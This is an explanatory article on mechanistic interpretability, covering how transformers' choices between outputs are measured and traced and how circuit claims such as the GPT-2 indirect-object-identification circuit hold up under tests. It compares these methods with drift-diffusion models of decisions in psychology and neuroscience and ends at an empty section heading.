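# How decisions form inside large neural networks

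## What counts as a decision inside a network, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. Much of its output amounts to a choice among alternatives, such as completing a sentence with one name rather than another, marking answer B in a multiple-choice test, refusing a request, or calling a search tool instead of answering directly. Researchers can record and change every number in the computation, which lets them investigate where the chosen alternative gained its lead over the others. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and it tries to break a trained network down into steps that a person can follow.

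"Decision" here means the selection of one output from a set of alternatives, and doesn't imply awareness. Psychologists and neuroscientists describe decisions in people and animals in terms of accumulating evidence, competing options and commitment, and interpretability researchers have borrowed these terms. Whether the terms fit a network has to be tested, and some of the obvious tests give a positive result for almost any network.

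### From text to a margin

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two sublayers. In the attention sublayer, units called attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP sublayer, short for "multi-layer perceptron", processes the information already at that position. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector is a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) gives the update as

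h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ and F is whatever that layer adds.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The program running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

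To study a choice between alternatives A and B, researchers usually work with the margin:

m = logit(A) − logit(B)

A positive margin m means A has the higher logit. If all options other than A and B have negligible probability, softmax gives A a probability of about 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The difference between the two log-probabilities also equals m, because the softmax denominator cancels.

The residual stream is a sum, so the margin is one too. Let c(i) be the vector that component i (a head or an MLP sublayer) added to the stream, w(A) and w(B) the unembedding columns for the two tokens, and r the factor by which the model rescaled the stream at the end. Apart from constant terms,

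m = Σ [w(A) − w(B)] · c(i) / r

and each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. A made-up network with five components shows the bookkeeping.

| Component | Contribution | Running margin | Probability of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| 3 | +1.2 | 1.9 | 0.870 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.750 |
| 5 | +1.4 | 2.5 | 0.924 |

Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it identifies the components that write the answer into the stream, which is different from finding the layer where the answer becomes visible. However, it misses components that affect the answer only indirectly. For example, an early head might copy the name of a city to the last position and contribute nothing directly to the margin, even though every later contribution depends on what it copied.

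Negative contributions are not necessarily errors. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) often found late-layer activity that appeared just before a likely token and lowered that token's score. They suspect that this activity regulates the model's confidence, but they are unsure of its exact role.

### Reading the network and intervening in it

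A logit lens gives the running margin in the table. It applies the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if no later layer existed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in a 2020 blog post. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes predictions as typically starting out diffuse and ending up sharp.

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same coding as the last layer, and sometimes they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) documents that in two small models, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens gives very high probability at many layers to the token the model has just read. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the final one.

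A linear probe is more general. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict, from the network's internal activity, things such as the final answer or whether the prompt is in French. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) traces part of the inspiration for the tuned lens to Alain and Bengio, who in 2016 used linear probes to extract predictions from the middle layers of image classifiers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, every layer may encode the prompt's language even though the network's choice between A and B depends on something else.

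Researchers have to change a network's internal activity to find out what the choice depends on. Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Steering adds a chosen direction, such as one that corresponds to a concept, to the residual stream during a run. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. It is the most controlled of these interventions because the experimenter decides exactly how the two runs differ.

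Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the internal activity. The corrupted run uses a matched prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activity overwritten by its clean value. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carried some of the difference. The size of the move, in margins, is

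effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the margin for Paris over Rome is 2.5 in the clean run, −1.5 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is (1.5 + 1.5) / (2.5 + 1.5) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. For example, a patched margin of 3.0 would give an effect of 1.125.

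The choice of scale affects the result. If we express the same three runs as two-way probabilities (0.924 clean, 0.182 corrupted, 0.818 patched), the effect is 0.86, because softmax flattens near 0 and 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

Zhang and Nanda also found that results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Earlier work on factual recall added random noise to the subject's tokens and located recall in a band of early-to-middle MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak in these layers two to five times higher than swapping in a real alternative subject did. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026) gives a similar warning about zero ablation.

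The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish between copying clean activity into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activity into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. For example, if the behaviour depends on a component C that responds only when both A and B are active, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one restores the behaviour, and breaking either one alone has no effect.

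Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers remove certain attention heads, "backup" heads that normally do little take over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a component that contributes 1.0 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.3, so a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing. Researchers who claim that a particular set of components, called a circuit, produces a behaviour must also test its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

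### Attribution graphs

Patching works well when the researcher already suspects that a particular part of the network affects the decision. An attribution graph is used to find such parts. It is a diagram of which features drove which others on one prompt. A feature is a unit of internal activity that responds to an identifiable concept.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP sublayers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the actual run, and add "error nodes"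 to supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Every direct influence is then linear, so the strength of an edge is the source feature's activity times a fixed weight, and the input to any feature is the sum of its incoming edges. The full graph is too big to read, so an algorithm prunes it. At the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

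Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph had one path from Dallas features through Texas features to Austin, joined by features for naming a capital, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer path, they intervened in the model, suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence, which the graph alone could not have provided, that the intermediate step mattered on this prompt.

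The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also describe a stand-in for the model, in which transcoders replace the MLP sublayers. In an 18-layer test model, making this replacement with the largest transcoder left the top next token unchanged on 50% of prompts. The sample excluded wrong predictions and very confident ones. Error nodes make the stand-in's outputs match the model's exactly on the prompt under study, but the two may still use different mechanisms.

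Frozen attention is probably the most awkward restriction for studying decisions. A graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention head attended there. If a model selects between two names by attending to one of them, the graph omits the selection itself. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, add in a joint note that each graph traces a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general.

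### The drift-diffusion model

The standard account of a simple two-way choice in psychology is the drift-diffusion model. It describes one quantity, x, that starts at zero and moves as evidence comes in:

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average rate at which the evidence favours the correct option, and s dW is random noise with strength s. The process ends when x reaches either the bound at +a, for the correct option, or the bound at −a, for the wrong one. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models in road traffic, lists the usual additions as a starting point nearer to one bound, which represents a prior leaning, and a fixed delay for perceiving and moving.

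The chance of ending at the correct bound is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

The average of exp(−2vx/s²) stays at its starting value of 1 throughout the process. So if P is the chance of finishing at +a, then P·exp(−2va/s²) + (1 − P)·exp(2va/s²) = 1, and solving for P gives the formula.

With v = 1 per second, s = 1 and a = 1, accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.881, and the mean time to a decision, (a/v)·tanh(va/s²), is 0.76 seconds. Moving the bounds out to a = 2 raises accuracy to 0.982 but also raises the mean time to 1.93 seconds. Changing a alone therefore produces the speed-accuracy trade-off.

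The model also has a statistical justification. *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space* (Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj, 2018) shows how x can stand for the log odds of one hypothesis against the other. Each independent observation adds the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose a right click is twice as probable when the correct answer is "right" as when it is "left", and a left click is half as probable. Each right click then adds 0.69 to the total, and each left click subtracts 0.69. Five right clicks and two left clicks bring the total to 2.08, or odds of 8 to 1 for "right".

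The drift-diffusion model's total and a transformer's margin are both sums, and the drift-diffusion accuracy formula has the same form as a two-option softmax. But each term in the drift-diffusion sum comes from a new observation, and more observations justify more confidence. The terms in a transformer's margin come from different components working on the same prompt, so a later layer may have received no new evidence.

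Some related models give each option its own accumulator. In a race model, the accumulators run independently and the first to reach its bound wins. In other models, they inhibit one another, so support for one option lowers its rival's total. Both kinds of model produce a winner, but for tracing mechanisms, only mutual inhibition counts as competition.

### When a rat makes up its mind

In the drift-diffusion model, commitment is the moment x hits a bound, after which further evidence has no effect. Luo, Kim and colleagues looked for such a moment in the brain in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025). Their rats heard randomly timed clicks from a speaker on each side and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. A rat could not respond until 1.5 seconds after putting its nose in a central port, so the timing of its movement did not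 reveal when it had chosen. Probes recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions.

Luo and colleagues fitted a model in which the state of the decision, z, changes according to a function F(z, u), where u is the sound input. The self-driven part of the change is F(z, 0), and the rest is input-driven. They did not build the drift-diffusion model into this fit. Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the change. Later, the activity evolved mainly under its own dynamics, in a direction largely at right angles to the earlier one. They proposed that this transition is the moment of commitment.

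They tested the proposal with a simpler model, a drift-diffusion process in which each neuron's relation to x changes once x reaches a bound. The model estimated a commitment time in 34.7% of trials, and these times varied widely relative to both the sound and the movement. If the estimates marked commitment, clicks before them should influence the choice and clicks after them should not. In the 9,397 trials with enough sound before and after the estimated time, the clicks' influence did drop abruptly to zero at that time. Accuracy was lower in trials without a detectable commitment time, as the model predicted.

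The test is demanding and the result is striking, but it rests on a minority of trials. The estimate also depends on the clicks as well as the neurons, through a model that already contains a bound. The Zuckerman Institute's *Have Researchers Glimpsed the Moment the Brain Commits to a Decision?* describes an intervention study that complements this one. Stine, Shadlen and colleagues recorded two brain areas in animals judging the direction of moving dots. Activity in the lateral intraparietal cortex fluctuated in a way that looked like evidence accumulating, and short bursts in the superior colliculus coincided with the end of deliberation. When the researchers inactivated the colliculus on one side, the animals seemed to have trouble ending deliberation for only one of the two choices.

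### What would count as each signature in a network

The rat heard its clicks over a fraction of a second, but a transformer has no single equivalent of that time. Within one pass, "earlier" and "later" refer to layers, and the whole prompt is present from the start. Across a text, they refer to tokens, and each new token is new input, whether a user supplied it or the model generated it. The rat's situation is closer to this second case. A finding about layers may not apply to tokens, so anyone describing when a network decides has to specify whether they mean at which layer or at which token.

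Evidence accumulation is the easiest signature to claim too quickly, because a logit lens often shows the margin growing from layer to layer, like x drifting towards a bound. A trained transformer should show this growth even when it simply looks up a memorised fact, since the architecture adds contributions together whatever the task, and training encourages each layer to improve on the one before. The tuned-lens paper measured this second tendency by comparing each layer's update with the direction in which the prediction error rises. In every layer, the two pointed in opposing directions at least 95% of the time.

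Averaging over prompts can also make sudden changes look gradual. If the margin jumps from 0 to 3 at layer 10 on one prompt, at layer 20 on another and at layer 30 on a third, the average rises by 1 at each of those layers. The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field during decisions* notes that slowly diverging averages fit both a gradual drift and sudden steps. It used single trials to tell them apart, and in that case the data favoured a gradual process.

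A better test would vary the input. Each new piece of evidence should shift an internal quantity by an amount that reflects its strength, and the quantity should keep the effect of earlier pieces. Even then, a transformer might not rely on a running total, because attention gives the last token access to all earlier ones and the network could tally everything at the end. Patching can separate the two possibilities. A researcher changes the stored total halfway through the text and leaves the words alone. If the final answer shifts accordingly, the network was using the running total.

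A change in softmax probabilities is not enough to show that options compete, because the probabilities sum to one and any gain for A is a loss for the rest. If A and B are the only options, with logits of 2 and 1, B has a probability of 0.27. Raising A's logit to 4 lowers B's probability to 0.05, even though the support for B hasn't changed. The margin between the logits has the same weakness, since it grows whether A rises or B falls. To show competition, a study has to demonstrate that strengthening A lowers B's logit or, better, weakens the upstream activity that supports B.

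A change in one raw logit can be misleading. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a large write in favour of A can shrink the contributions to every other token through the final rescaling. A fall in B's logit is therefore informative only if it is larger than the fall in the logits of unrelated tokens. In some studies, the margin is between giving an answer and declining to give one, rather than between two answers.

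Researchers use "settled" for three different findings, and the differences matter more than the word suggests.

The weakest finding is that a choice is readable, meaning that a lens or a probe can predict it from internal activity before the output. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in rats during trials in which the evidence could change direction. The neurons encoded a provisional choice throughout, and their firing reversed when a model of the animal's behaviour predicted a change of mind, so an observer could read the choice while it could still change.

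A choice has stopped changing once the leading alternative stays ahead until the output. This describes a single undisturbed run, and researchers can establish it only after the run ends. In the five-component example, A leads from the first component onwards, so by this standard the choice was final after that component, when A's margin was 0.2.

A choice is resistant when new input or an intervention that would have reversed it earlier no longer does so. The rat study tested for this with ordinary clicks. The five-component example has no resistance because its margin is a plain sum. Subtracting 3 after the first component has the same effect as subtracting it after the fourth, since either way the final margin falls from 2.5 to −0.5 and B wins. Components in real networks, however, respond to disturbances. If later components offset 70% of the loss, the final margin would be 1.6 and A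 would still win. That alone would be robustness, which a network might have at every layer. Commitment requires that the same intervention reverse the choice before some point and fail to reverse it afterward. A fair comparison must also account for the fact that an intervention at a late layer has fewer layers left to amplify it and may fail for that reason alone.

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, looked for the rats' transition directly in language models. It splits the change in a system's state into a part that the input predicts and a further part that only the system's own previous state predicts. The self-driven part was larger in recordings from animals, while the input-driven part was larger in five language models working through multi-step answers. Across the generated tokens, no model showed a rise in self-sustaining activity at the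 point of commitment. However, the animals and the models did different tasks, and whether a model counts as input-driven depends on how many dimensions the analysis allows for the input. The method also fails when applied to layers. On an artificial chain of stages with no feedback, its persistence measure was about 0.5 when it should have been zero. The negative result therefore applies only across tokens, and the study does not settle whether a choice becomes resistant somewhere between the first layer and the last.

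## Choosing between two names: a circuit and the tests it has faced

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has an obvious next word, "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names, and later work on circuits has used this account as its standard test case. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. That is tiny by current standards, so the IOI circuit is now mainly a historical example of what a full account of a choice looks like.

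GPT-2 small is good at this choice. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The right name scored higher than the repeated name on 99.3% of prompts, and its margin averaged 3.56 across all prompts. Its average probability was only 49%, presumably because many other words can follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which would make sense if the right name had to beat every other word in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues explain how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

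### How "Mary" gets ahead

A person could solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do something close to this. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that sends a head's altered output only to chosen destinations, such as the final logits or the inputs of particular later heads, while the other attention heads keep their original values. They took the replacement activity from prompts that used the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

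The model first has to detect that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Previous token heads and induction heads together supply the same information by another route. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", so induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". Induction heads usually help a transformer continue a repeated pattern by raising the score of B after "A B … A". In this circuit, their output gives later heads the position of the first "John".

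The information then has to reach the end of the prompt. Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") operate at the last word, "to", and attend mostly to the second "John". Their output changes the queries of later heads. A head's query determines where it attends, so these later heads attend less to "John".

Three name mover heads perform the last step. They are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero. They attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

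The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so the selection depends on where they attend. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads. They had found that this output carries two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. They built prompts that reversed either signal, or replaced the name with an unrelated one, and patched in the S-inhibition output from those prompts. The average margins for the right name were:

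| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

m ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

In the formula, p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, while t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal margin. If the position signal is reversed and the name signal is intact, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, so the position signal outweighs the name signal and the margin favors "John". With both signals reversed, the margin is nearly the same size as the original but has the opposite sign. Changing the output of four heads was enough to reverse the choice, which is the best evidence in the paper about where the choice happens.

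### Elimination rather than competition

The repetition of "John" triggers the S-inhibition heads, which weaken the support for "John" before it reaches the logits. The experiments don't show that stronger support for "Mary" would also weaken "John", so although the effect looks like competition between the names, "Mary" wins by being the name left over. Attention weights also sum to one, so when the name movers attend less to "John", the weight must go elsewhere, and "Mary" can gain without any new evidence in its favour.

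If repetition counts against a name, repeating "Mary" should make the model favor "Mary" less. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence about the gift. The average margin fell to 1.23, and "John" scored higher than "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, "John" scored higher on only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Wang and colleagues do not claim to fully understand the model's behavior on these prompts, but their account did predict a weakness that ordinary IOI prompts would not reveal.

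The two weighted signals in the formula describe the same repeated name and reach the name movers through the same four heads. So the experiments give no sign of a running total, although the formula also resembles evidence accumulation.

### Negative heads, backup heads and self-repair

Two heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right answer less likely. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads and speculate that they help the model hedge. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is 0.001 the loss is 6.9, and if it is 0.01 the loss is 4.6, so being a little less confident greatly reduces the loss on the worst mistakes. Similar heads matter when a model's memory conflicts with its prompt, which a later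 section covers.

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. They expected the model to fail, but the margin fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backup name mover heads. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers even without the knockout. The other four vary, and two of them attend equally to both names. The researchers set the cut-off for inclusion at an effect of 2%, which they describe as arbitrary.

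The negative heads also contributed to the recovery. After the knockout, they lowered the score for "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery to these two heads and finds that the backup heads use a different mechanism. Made-up numbers show how negative heads can produce a recovery without doing the work of the removed heads. Suppose the name movers contribute +3.0 to the margin, the negative heads −1.5 and everything else +2.0, for a total of 3.5. Removing the name movers should leave 0.5. But if the negative heads mostly respond to a name that earlier heads have promoted, their contribution might shrink to −0.3, leaving a margin of 1.7. The model would then recover 1.2 of the 3.0 it lost, or 40%, only because the negative heads subtract less.

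The label "backup" can also be misleading. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads within a layer run in parallel, and the third name mover is in a later layer, so knocking out the name movers cannot have changed how 9.0 and 9.7 behave. Their measured effect could still have grown, because if an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the final rescaling magnifies everything that remains.

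*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identifies this rescaling as one cause of self-repair, the general name for such compensation. Another is a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it once the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families and sizes when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts, and on some it more than made up for the loss.

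It is unclear why models do this. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, because this training technique randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still encourage it.

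Surviving the loss of all three name movers makes the choice robust, but it doesn't show commitment.

### The original tests

Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. To test it, they ran the model with every attention head outside the circuit set to its average output over the three-name prompts. They left the MLP sublayers in place. F(M) is the full model's average margin, and F(C) is the circuit's.

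Faithfulness is the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|. It was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful and still omit half the story. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model and compared what was left:

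incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This difference should be small for every possible K. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search that added heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible found values of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin. The paper acknowledges that the circuit failed this hardest version of the test.

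Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing the head after removing K clearly changed the margin. Every head passed, although the weakest changed the margin by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Counting the heads in its groups gives 13, half as many as in the full circuit, yet its margin was within 0.1 of the model's. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better choice. It was less complete under random knockouts, but the deliberate search found similarly large differences in both circuits.

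### What a faithfulness score depends on

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it with other reasonable choices. When they ablated individual connections between components instead of the whole output of a head, the typical score rose well above 100%. This complicates the original result because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections. The score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced activity with values from a single three-name prompt instead of an average. It also fell when they ablated at every token position, whereas the original test had treated the circuit's specified positions separately.

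The order of the names also mattered. Prompts that begin "John and Mary" and then repeat "John" gave higher scores than prompts that begin "Mary and John". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern in circuits that an automated method extracted from GPT-2. Each circuit in its comparison of name orders scored higher on the "John and Mary" order, whichever order the method had used to find it.

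Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activity with its average over the three-name prompts removes the information about which name is right but preserves the information that a name should come next. A circuit tested this way only has to choose between names. Setting activity to zero removes both kinds of information, so the circuit must also include the components that lead the model to produce a name at all. Which circuit is correct therefore depends on which of these tasks it is meant to explain.

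An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. In this made-up example, a positive margin favours the right name.

| Prompt | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 125% |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −17% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 500% |
| 5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −100% |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.3 | 116% |

Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives a faithfulness of exactly 100%. Yet the circuit and the model pick different names on prompts 3 and 5. The model is correct on prompt 3, and the circuit is correct on prompt 5. Averaging each prompt's percentage instead gives 116%, mostly because the model's margin on prompt 4 is so small that a modest difference from it is a large percentage.

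Miller and colleagues found both problems in the real circuit. Averaging the percentages gave a much higher score than the original method of dividing the averages. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

### The model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its successes, and found cases like prompt 5 in the example. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 test prompts. With average ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because the test allowed only two answers, the circuit must have given the correct name on the other 84.8% of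 those errors. Its faithfulness was 0.956, on a scale where 0 is the margin with all the heads ablated and 1 is the full model's margin.

Errors this rare hardly affect an average, so they didn't show up in the faithfulness score. But they matter for explaining how the model decides. A circuit that produces the right answer when the model gives the wrong one has left out whatever made the model choose wrongly.

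To find what the circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched all 144 heads at 25 kinds of token position and added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correctly answered prompts fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the improvement did not come from making the circuit wrong more often.

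One of the missing influences was the object that changes hands. On the 137 prompts whose errors the larger circuit newly reproduced, the researchers substituted information about a different object, as if "gave a bone to" had read "gave a snack to". This restored the correct name on 107 of them. When they repeated the substitution but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. In a separate experiment, they fed the altered S-inhibition signal from the larger circuit to the name movers in the original one. That alone reproduced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

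Most of these errors also depend on the S-inhibition heads directing the name movers, so the main step in the original account is still supported. However, the account left out some of the input to that step. The rule "discard the repeated name" does not include bones or snacks, but the model's choice can depend on them when it makes an error.

### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideals behind circuits into three strict statistical tests:

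- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each get the higher score on about half the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

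The IOI circuit failed all three tests. Two artificial networks that researchers had built to contain known circuits passed all three, so passing is possible. But the tests are strict. A circuit whose margin was 1% too low on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because the full model would always score higher.

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that every head matters under some set of knockouts, because Shi and colleagues tested whether each connection matters in the circuit as it stands.

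The circuit did much better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful, even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. The 26 heads are thus a meaningful part of the computation, though not a fully self-contained mechanism.

Sampling error can also make a circuit seem to pass a test that it fails. Researchers commonly measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and report whether it passes a threshold. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), examined how often this practice accepts a false claim that a small enough set of heads passes the threshold, when the best such set falls half a percentage point short. It accepted such claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Testing many candidate circuits makes this worse, because one of them is likely to pass by luck.

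### When a patch creates its own effect

All the experiments so far changed whole heads or connections. Researchers often want to be more precise and patch a single direction in the network's activity, hoping it corresponds to one concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the network does not normally use that direction.

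A layer with only two numbers, (u, v), shows why. Suppose u depends on the names in the prompt, but later layers ignore it. They respond to v, but v is 0 on every prompt of this kind. Let the clean activity be (1, 0) and the corrupted activity be (−1, 0). Replacing the corrupted activity with the clean one changes only u, so the output stays the same.

Now patch only the direction halfway between the two axes, d = (1, 1)/√2. The patch adds

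d (d · Δ)

to the corrupted activity, where Δ = (2, 0) is the difference between the clean and corrupted values. This comes to (1, 1), so the patched activity is (0, 1). The patch has converted a difference in u, which has no effect, into a change in v, which does. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant parallel pathway.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in an MLP sublayer lowered the margin by 46.7%, while patching the sublayer's whole output raised it by 8%. In the residual stream, by contrast, patching one direction lowered the margin by 140.7% and patching the whole vector lowered it by 123.6%, so the two results broadly agreed.

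Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues also think that patching a direction can be informative if other evidence supports it, which narrows the disagreement. An easy check is to patch the whole component as well. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has almost none, the direction patch has probably activated a pathway that the model was not using.

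### Other circuits and larger models

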